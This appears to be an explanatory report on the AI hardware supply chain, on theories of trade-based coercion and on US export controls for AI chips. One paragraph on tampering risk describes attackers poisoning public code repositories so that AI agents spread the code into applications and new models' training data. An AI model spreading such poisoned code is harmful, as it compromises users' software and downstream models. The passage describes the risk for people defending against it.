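# How countries manage AI chips and other inputs from suppliers they do not trust

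## What must a country obtain from others to build and run AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised chips in large data centres. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, images and code while thousands of chips adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. The model also needs chips each time someone uses it. Making these chips requires factories, precision machines, memory, refined minerals and design software, and almost no country has all of these at home.

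A critical input is anything a country needs to build or run AI and cannot quickly replace, such as chips, memory, minerals, rented computing power, or a finished model. A handful of countries supply most of these inputs, and many of those countries distrust their customers or one another. The United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China. China has restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. European governments buy cloud services from American companies, which the US government could order to stop serving them.

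### From minerals to a model

Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, takes those estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and follows the industry step by step. These are among the firms he treats as most important:

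| Step | Leading suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan |
| Wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
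| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Alibaba | United States, China |

An Nvidia processor starts as quartz, which refiners purify into silicon and wafer makers grow into crystals and slice into thin discs. The equipment around the chip uses other minerals, including gallium in power electronics, germanium in optical fibre and rare earths in magnets. China refines most of the world's supply of all three. Some of the materials a chip factory consumes cost very little, but the factory cannot easily replace them because a substitute must meet extreme purity standards and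 pass long testing.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the processor, and other companies manufacture it. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which simulates the circuit, checks it and prepares the pattern for the factory. A new competitor to the three main suppliers of this software would need design tools, libraries of ready-made circuit blocks and the specifications of each factory's process, all of which have to work together. Nvidia is far ahead in chip design. Its chips provide over 60% of total AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and Huawei of China has a small but growing share.

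The factory then prints the design. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for each layer until the wafer carries finished chips. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. But a factory with ASML's machines still could not produce chips without suppliers of etching and inspection equipment.

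Most chip designers hire a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make their chips. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, as the Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reported from the same research in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These shares understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips because they also count older and simpler chips. The industry labels manufacturing generations in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip,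 according to Stanford HAI's survey.

A processor sits idle when it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking several memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Buyers depend on three firms for HBM. SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research data in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then. The research firm Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

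In the third quarter, China's main memory maker, CXMT, had 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory chip used to make HBM. This figure is also from Counterpoint, as reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year while the quantity shipped grew only about 4%, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Most new factories will not open until 2028, and customers now compete to secure supply more than they bargain over price. A country can therefore run short of memory chips even if no government restricts its supply.

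Packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a common base. TSMC leads here too, with a technology it calls CoWoS, and a fault at this late stage can ruin several expensive chips at once. *Data on AI chip components* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, converts the volume of each AI chip into the HBM, CoWoS packaging and processor wafers it uses, and compares the total with world supply. The total matters because rival chip designers often queue for the same components. After packaging, Taiwanese manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build servers. These servers also need switches, optical links, power equipment and cooling, and a shortage of any one of these can leave delivered processors idle.

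Most of the finished servers go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Everyone else can buy chips or rent them. Renting gives a customer remote access, which means using chips in a data centre elsewhere without receiving the hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world's cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, according to Synergy Research data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Those shares cover all rented computing, including AI.

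The model is the last link in the chain. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, class the United States and China as producer states and all other countries as dependent to varying degrees. They estimate that the two producers account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. American developers mostly keep their best models on servers they control and sell access to them. Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but revenue is a poor guide to how many people use a model that is free to download.

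### Suppliers that are also buyers

Every large power buys some of what it needs for AI from others. The United States is strongest in chip design, design software, chipmaking machines and cloud services, but its companies rely on Taiwan for fabrication and packaging, on South Korea for most of their HBM and on China for refined minerals. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, which reduces but does not end their dependence on Taiwan.

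China assembles much of the world's electronics and has large capacity in older types of chip, but it lacks enough advanced chips and the best machines for making them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In a separate study, Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade. It found China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The United States is also dependent on other countries for chips, so a war over Taiwan would still threaten its supply.

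The European company ASML sells the one machine that no advanced chipmaker can do without, though it cannot build that machine without outside suppliers of optics, lasers and electronics. Europe buys much of what comes later in the supply chain. All of its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. SAP, with around 1% of the market, is the only European company among the cloud providers for which Haranas gives a market share.

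Marciniak describes the AI supply chain as asymmetric interdependence, in which each side needs the others, but not equally, and a lead at one step does not make up for a weakness at the next. A separate body of theory covers how governments turn this imbalance into pressure.

### What buyers and sellers fear

Cut-off risk is the risk that a supplier, or the supplier's government, will stop the supply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no fast way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski write that companies and public bodies in allied countries got no notice and had no remedy under their contracts.

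Goods that do arrive carry tampering risk, the risk that someone has altered a chip, program or model so that it spies, fails or misbehaves. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who "poison" public code repositories. AI agents that work with the poisoned code can spread it into applications and other repositories, and it may reach the training data of new models. The effects may take weeks or months to appear, so a buyer's tests on delivery can easily miss them.

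Sellers worry about diversion, in which a controlled item moves from an approved buyer or place to a prohibited one. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap strongly suggests smuggling but does not prove it.

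Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Chips that report their location would reassure sellers worried about diversion, but would also make buyers more worried about spying. A country that adds a Chinese supplier in case the United States cuts it off has one more supplier to check for tampering.

### The vocabulary of export control

Governments guard against diversion mainly through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. An export is any transfer out of the country, and sending a file over the internet can count as one. A re-export is a later transfer from the receiving country to another. If a Malaysian company buys American servers and ships them to China, American law treats the shipment to China as a re-export and can require a licence for it, even though the servers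 had already left the United States.

A licence is official permission for a transaction, often with conditions on who may use the goods and where. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses licences. The foreign direct product rule extends BIS's authority to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. BIS also regulates some transfers that cross no border. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the June 2026 order applied to foreigners living there. Remote access is hard to fit into these definitions because the customer may be in one country while the chips stay in another.

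A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. Market share alone does not create a chokepoint; Marciniak also counts the cost of switching, the time a customer needs to approve a substitute, the stocks on hand and the time it takes to build new capacity. For example, Amazon has a quarter of the cloud market, but a customer with portable software can move to a competitor, whereas a chipmaker that loses access to ASML cannot buy an EUV machine from anyone else.

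### What a state can do

The main responses are to deny, stockpile, diversify, substitute, verify and ally, and most governments combine several. When a supplying country's government denies an input to a rival, it hurts the rival at first, because the rival cannot approve new suppliers quickly. Over a longer period, Marciniak argues, denial encourages the rival to hoard, subsidise its own industry and build a parallel supply chain.

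Stockpiling works better for minerals than for chips, which lose value as faster ones appear, and it is impossible for cloud services. An open-weight model is easy to keep because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later decides, as long as the country has chips to run it.

A country can diversify by adding suppliers, but the benefit depends on where those suppliers get their own inputs. A second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same foundry, packaging line and memory makers. Substitution goes further by replacing the foreign input with a domestic product or a different technology. Besides the cost of a factory, a new chip may require its users to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

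Verification means inspecting and testing what arrives, or tracking what has been sold. It addresses tampering and diversion but does not help a buyer whose deliveries have stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, among other measures against such a cutoff, that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access with the producer states. Such a guarantee would depend on the producer's willingness to honour it under pressure, and in June 2026 the United States' allies lost access to Anthropic's models along with everyone else.

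## How can a supplier use a country's dependence against it?

A customer that needs its supplier more than the supplier needs it is poorly placed to demand guarantees. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, builds a theory of trade and political power on this imbalance. If two countries stop trading, both lose, but one usually loses less, and its government can threaten to stop the trade unless the other makes concessions. Hirschman called this the influence effect. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in Central and Eastern Europe, whose exports Germany bought at more than world prices. He thought that overpaying could help but was unnecessary, because a country that gains from ordinary trade already has something to lose. Some readers mistakenly thought that overpaying was all he meant by influence.

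The smaller economy can be the stronger side. The Dutch economy is far smaller than China's, but ASML can find other customers for its EUV machines more easily than a Chinese chipmaker can find another supplier.

Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a government uses trade to build up stocks and shifts its purchases towards reliable partners, so that others have less to threaten it with. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, sees both effects today. The Trump administration has used tariffs and export controls to press countries to invest in the United States and give American firms better access to their markets, while other countries have stockpiled rare earths and tried to make more of their own semiconductors. Eichengreen notes that Germany deliberately arranged its trade to create dependence in the 1930s, whereas Trump inherited a large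 market and a lead in technology.

### Power at the centre of a network

Hirschman compared pairs of trading partners. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies whole networks, in which a third country may be able to decide whether two others can do business. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a payment system is more useful when more banks belong to it, and a busy factory has lower costs and learns from more customers. So a few nodes become hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can use it against distant countries. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in such a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

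SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, became a hub that governments could use against other countries, though nobody had planned it for that purpose. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank was developing a messaging system, and its American competitors and several European banks feared depending on it. They founded SWIFT in 1973 as a jointly owned alternative. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on SWIFT, so a government that wanted to isolate another country's banks could put pressure on a single organisation.

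Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways to use a hub. In the chokepoint effect, a government stops others from using the hub or penalises them for doing so. In the panopticon effect, it leaves the hub open and collects information from what passes through. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies gathered vast amounts of data from the country's internet and telephone companies. The United States did not use those companies to cut other countries off, partly because it had no institutions for doing so and partly because several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

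A government therefore needs legal authority over a hub and an agency able to use it. SWIFT is based near Brussels, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act against SWIFT's users only when all its members agreed. In the chip trade, the United States has such an agency, BIS, but its legal authority over the hubs is less complete because ASML and TSMC are foreign companies. It must persuade their governments or extend its own rules to the companies. Export licensing also gives BIS some of the panopticon effect, because applicants must disclose who wants which chips.

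Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose view of interdependence Farrell and Newman dispute, expected power to spread out. They argued that networks have several hubs and that imbalances shrink as other countries fill the gaps. Nye later added that governments hesitate to attack rivals they depend on. The market for advanced chips has so far fitted Farrell and Newman's account better. TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record in 2026, after governments had spent years paying to spread production around the world.

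Nye's point about restraint has more support. Eichengreen observes that Hirschman paid little attention to retaliation because the countries Germany targeted were too weak to retaliate. China, by contrast, answered American tariffs and export controls with its own tariffs and mineral controls, and the two governments agreed to a truce in late 2025. Farrell and Newman also accept that their theory does not fit every market. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no government controls a point through which all of it must pass.

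### A formal model of coercion

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models these ideas mathematically. One country, the hegemon, controls an input that firms everywhere want. Every government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. The hegemon then gives each foreign firm a non-negotiable choice between meeting a demand and losing the input. The firms decide whether to comply, and then production takes place.

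A firm will meet the hegemon's demand if doing so costs no more than the profit it would lose without the input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns 100 with the input and 70 without it. The hegemon can demand up to 30, which would leave the firm no better off than if it had no access to the input. If the firm's government has subsidised a domestic substitute that lets the firm earn 85 without the input, the hegemon can demand only 15. The hegemon therefore gains when substitutes are poor, and in the model it presses foreign firms to use less of them.

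In the basic version of the model, which covers payments and other financial services, every country responds by cutting itself off completely from the hegemon's services. A service works better when more firms use it, so each firm that chooses the hegemon's service makes the domestic one slightly worse. Because the hegemon will take all the gains from its own service, a government loses nothing by banning that service and supporting the domestic one. When all governments do this, every country is worse off than if none had been able to coerce the others. The hegemon does better if it commits in advance, perhaps through an international organisation, to take only a small share of foreign firms' profits, so that other countries keep enough of the gains to stay in its network.

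This complete separation depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one hegemon, that its targets cannot retaliate, and that it loses nothing by punishing a firm because each firm is tiny. In a more general version of the model, countries still move away from the hegemon's inputs but need not abandon them. The theory also assumes that the hegemon wants something from its targets. A government that withholds chips to hold back a rival's AI development offers no deal that the rival could accept, so a promise to demand less would not help either side.

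*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) also examines a hegemon's choice of whom to threaten. A company considers only its own losses, so the hegemon can sometimes obtain a concession worth much more to the hegemon than the company loses by complying. Clayton and colleagues argue that pressing a government instead gives up some of this advantage, but the government may influence companies that the hegemon has little direct power over.

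The most useful result for buyers is that a hegemon's power over price rises most steeply as its share of a country's imports nears 100%. According to Clayton and colleagues, if the hegemon withholds its share, s, of a country's imports of some input, the effective price of those imports rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(e − 1)), where e measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier's product with another's. For financial services, they set e at 1.78, so the price rises about 8-fold if the hegemon controls 80% of imports, 19-fold at 90% and more than 360-fold at 99%. For other goods and services, they set e at 6, and a hegemon with 90% can raise the price by only about 58%.

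An independent supplier with a tenth of the market can therefore remove much of the hegemon's power, if it can expand. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell the target as much as it wants at unchanged prices. This is plausible for a small country, but Samsung could not take over all of TSMC's orders. Using 2019 trade data, Clayton and colleagues also estimate that finance is an important source of American power and that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing, but their categories are too broad to isolate chips or rare earths.

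### How threats wear out a chokepoint

Companies normally have little reason to buy a worse product from a new supplier, so the new supplier has few customers, high costs and little chance to improve. A cut-off, or a credible threat of one, gives many buyers a reason to switch at the same time and gives their governments a reason to pay for the switch. Once the buyers have built factories and rewritten software, they have already paid most of the cost of switching, so they may keep using the substitute even if the original supplier comes back.

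In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American parts. It reversed the decision within months, but Farrell and Newman think the episode led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Financial sanctions have had a similar effect. Russia has promoted its own system for bank messages, and about 1,700 banks now take part, directly or indirectly, in China's payment system, according to Eichengreen. He warns that export controls could likewise leave the United States facing a more technologically capable China.

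How allies react may matter more than how rivals do. Western European countries have authority over some important hubs and could credibly set up alternatives to others. Farrell and Newman agree with Drezner that the United States is most likely to lose its network power if its allies decide it has abused that power and leave.

The main reply is that some steps in chipmaking take a decade or more to copy. ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. A follower may need less time because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have used it, but it would also have to replace ASML's specialised suppliers.

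If a supplier's government believes that the next few years of AI development matter most, it may reasonably use a chokepoint now even though doing so will eventually destroy the chokepoint. This reasoning is weaker for products that a rival can copy in two or three years. It is also weaker when the government makes threats long before it acts, because the rival can start work on a replacement at the first credible threat. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about timing in finance, arguing that a country must start building a new financial system before a cut-off because it cannot build one soon enough afterwards.

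### What a second source is worth

The expected loss from a cut-off indicates how much a buyer might spend on protection. In an invented example, an input is worth 10 billion a year to a country, there is a 5% chance each year that the supply stops, and a replacement takes two years to arrange. A cut-off would cost 20 billion, so the expected loss is 5% of that, or 1 billion a year.

A second source that could take over immediately and in full would save at most 1 billion a year, so the country should pay no more than that for it unless the source also brings lower prices or the country is willing to pay extra to avoid a rare disaster. If a replacement took ten years, the expected loss would be 5 billion a year. A product that is slow to copy therefore gives the buyer more reason to pay for an alternative, even as it gives the supplier more power.

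A second supplier protects a country less if the same event can stop both. In the table, each supplier can meet the country's full demand and has about a 5% chance of stopping supply in any year.

| Supply arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of losing all supply in a year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 1 billion |
| Two suppliers under one export law, which causes all cut-offs | 5% | 1 billion |
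| Two suppliers under one export law, which causes four-fifths of cut-offs | about 4% | about 0.8 billion |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.25% | 0.05 billion |

If the two suppliers are independent, the chance that both stop in the same year is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Including cases where one stops a year after the other, before a replacement is ready, roughly doubles the expected loss, to about 0.1 billion. Having a second supplier still removes about nine-tenths of the original expected loss. But if one government's export law covers both suppliers and causes every cut-off, having a second supplier does not reduce the loss.

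The foreign direct product rule can bring suppliers in different countries under American law, so they are not necessarily independent of one another. Governments can also act together. Clayton and colleagues find that an American coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan controls more than 80% or 90% of many countries' imported financial services. A country that buys from American, Dutch and Korean firms may therefore face the same political risk with all three.

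A second source can also change the 5% chance of a cut-off. It may lower the chance, because a supplier's government gains less from threatening a buyer that has an alternative. But if the second source is Chinese, an American government that fears diversion may become more willing to cut off supplies.

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) propose a general rule for how much dependence a country should accept. It should open itself to foreign technology until the benefit of opening a little further equals the added risk. Their model assumes, for simplicity, that risk rises in proportion to openness, but calculations by Clayton and colleagues suggest that the last step to complete dependence is much more dangerous than the earlier ones. If so, a country should be willing to pay a lot for its first small independent source and much less for each later one.

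### Owned chips and rented services

An embargo on chips stops new deliveries, but chips already in a country's data centres keep working. Access to rented computing power and hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, can end the same day, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

In the invented example above, the country uses a service of this kind and loses the full 10 billion a year from the first day. Suppose instead that it owns its chips, and that after an embargo they provide 80% of the input's value in the first year and 60% in the second. The embargo then costs 2 billion in the first year and 4 billion in the second, or 6 billion in all, and the expected loss falls from 1 billion a year to 0.3 billion. Owning the chips is therefore worth up to 0.7 billion a year more than renting them, before any extra cost of buying and running them.

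This protection fades as newer chips appear. Marciniak adds that some AI chips work well only with particular software. A country that owns five-year-old chips would still have computing power during an embargo, but it would need more electricity for the same work and fall further behind competitors with newer chips.

Some governments require companies to store data inside the country, but this does little to protect against a foreign supplier cutting off service. The programs that use the data may still depend on foreign cloud services, models trained abroad, or foreign speech and translation services reached over the internet. Singh and Sengupta warn that even a domestically developed model may gradually come to rely on foreign services through updates and connections to other software. Running everything on a country's own premises or in a national cloud reduces these risks, but they note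 that it may be very expensive.

Renting out computing power gives the supplier's government both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing power they use, and its government may be able to demand those records. Under its PRISM surveillance programme, the United States had substantial legal authority to make technology companies hand over information about foreigners. The company can also suspend a customer and later restore the service, whereas a government cannot easily recall a chip that a customer has already installed. A supplier that distrusts its customer may therefore prefer renting to selling chips, although renting lets the customer use the newest chips without importing any.

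## How do American export controls decide who may buy AI chips?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges the sale of an AI chip by what the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer, and what the buyer will use it for. The rules mostly do not apply to weak chips. A powerful chip needs a licence if its destination, the buyer's owner or the intended use raises concern.

A sale that needs a licence may still be approved. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects the application unless the seller makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without that presumption. Since 2025, much of the American argument over chip sales to China has been about which of these two policies should apply to which chips.

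### What the chip is

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each one combines a multiplication and an addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. Manufacturers usually publish speeds that already include this doubling. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for calculations that skip some of the zeros in the data, but BIS ignores that figure.

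The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon from advanced manufacturing processes counts. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of it, and so a density of about 19. Since October 2023 a data-centre chip has fallen under the controls if it meets any row of this table:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
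| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Density matters because a customer can connect many small chips to do the work of a large one. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of about 4,000, under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19, so it would remain in the upper category. Lowering the density requires spreading the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive.

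BIS adopted these thresholds because Nvidia had quickly designed chips that the previous thresholds did not cover. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a score of about 5,000 and a connection of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processor unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later slowed the H100's connection in the same way and sold that version as the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and added performance density.

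Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and a density of 2.9, just below 3.2. Its TPP is about one-seventh of the H100's. But its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but very useful for running them, a difference that neither TPP nor density measures.

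### Where the chip goes and who owns the buyer

A Japanese carmaker can normally buy H100s for a data centre in Japan without a licence, but a sale to a buyer in China requires one because China is in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the October 2023 rule applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for all 22 countries then on that list and for Macau. Sellers also need a licence for most countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4, which the United States considers security or missile-proliferation risks.

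In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip export controls to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts buyers with an American parent company if the seller files reports. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers but which BIS never enforced.

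If the rules looked only at a buyer's location, a Chinese company could avoid them by opening a subsidiary in Japan. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have therefore needed a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is. Some companies came to doubt that this requirement still applied when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, because that rule had rewritten parts of the same regulations. BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the requirement had remained in force throughout, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

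The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also names individual companies on its Entity List, and sellers usually need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Because a listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name, BIS extended the restrictions in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this change in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Sellers still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company because its parent is Chinese, but the suspension lets the subsidiary buy many less sensitive goods without one.

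### What the buyer will use it for

A seller also needs a licence if it knows that the buyer intends a restricted use, such as developing nuclear weapons or missiles or supporting Chinese military intelligence. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. The November 2026 rule expanded the restricted uses to include data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

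A chip's use is the hardest of the four facts to establish. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP, and company records usually show who owns the buyer, but the same processor can run a shopping site's chatbot and later a weapons simulation. The controls on China rely heavily on the chip's performance and the buyer's ownership partly because officials cannot observe how the chip is used.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

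A chip that TSMC ships from Taiwan to Malaysia may never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. The version for AI chips has three parts:

1. The item must be of a controlled type, such as a chip above the TPP thresholds or a server containing one.
2. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant in which an essential machine is itself the product of such technology.
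3. It must be going to a place or company that the rule covers.

Almost every advanced chip meets the second condition, because designers use American software and foundries use American machines. The designer does not have to be American. In 2020 BIS used an earlier version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed itself.

The third condition has almost disappeared. The rule originally covered AI chips bound for particular countries or for companies based in those countries, but since January 2025 it has covered AI chips bound for anywhere in the world. BIS kept this scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip therefore remains under American law wherever it goes, even after a foreign buyer resells it, though not every sale needs a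 licence.

The United States has no police powers in Taiwan, but TSMC has strong reasons to comply because it needs American machines and sells mainly to American customers. A small trading company that resells servers has less to lose. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economy ministry plans to align Taiwanese rules with the American one under a trade agreement with the United States. Taiwanese officials could then use their own law against resellers that American officials cannot reach.

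### Designs from unapproved firms

A foundry can follow these rules only if it knows what it is making and for whom. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after Huawei had lost access to TSMC. News reports traced the order to another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a data-centre chip in the upper category. Unless it can overcome that presumption, it must obtain a licence wherever such a chip would need one.

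The foundry could do so in three ways: BIS could have approved or authorised the chip's designer, the foundry could package the chip itself and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or a packaging company on a BIS list could confirm the count. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip below the limit is unlikely to be a leading AI processor. Smaller designers without approved status mostly relied on the transistor count, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The BIS list has 24 packaging companies, six of them Korean.

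The November 2026 rule removes both forms of the transistor count for designers that are located in D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries or in the five newly added countries, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. These designers can rely only on approval or authorisation. 이 describes the scheme BIS wants to stop, in which a Chinese investor sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, divides a large AI chip into pieces with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and orders the pieces from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

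The new rule also affects chip designers with no connection to China. A Singaporean company that designs a modest camera chip may now have to wait for American approval before a foundry will ship its order, and the Korean industry fears losing business as a result. Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries have had an easier route because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) temporarily treats them as authorised. In April 2026, BIS postponed the change to this treatment from April 13 to December 31, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

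### The H20 reversal and the revenue deal

The October 2022 and October 2023 rules aimed mainly to keep finished AI chips from China. In December 2024, BIS also targeted China's ability to make its own. It restricted HBM sold separately from a processor and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 entities to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

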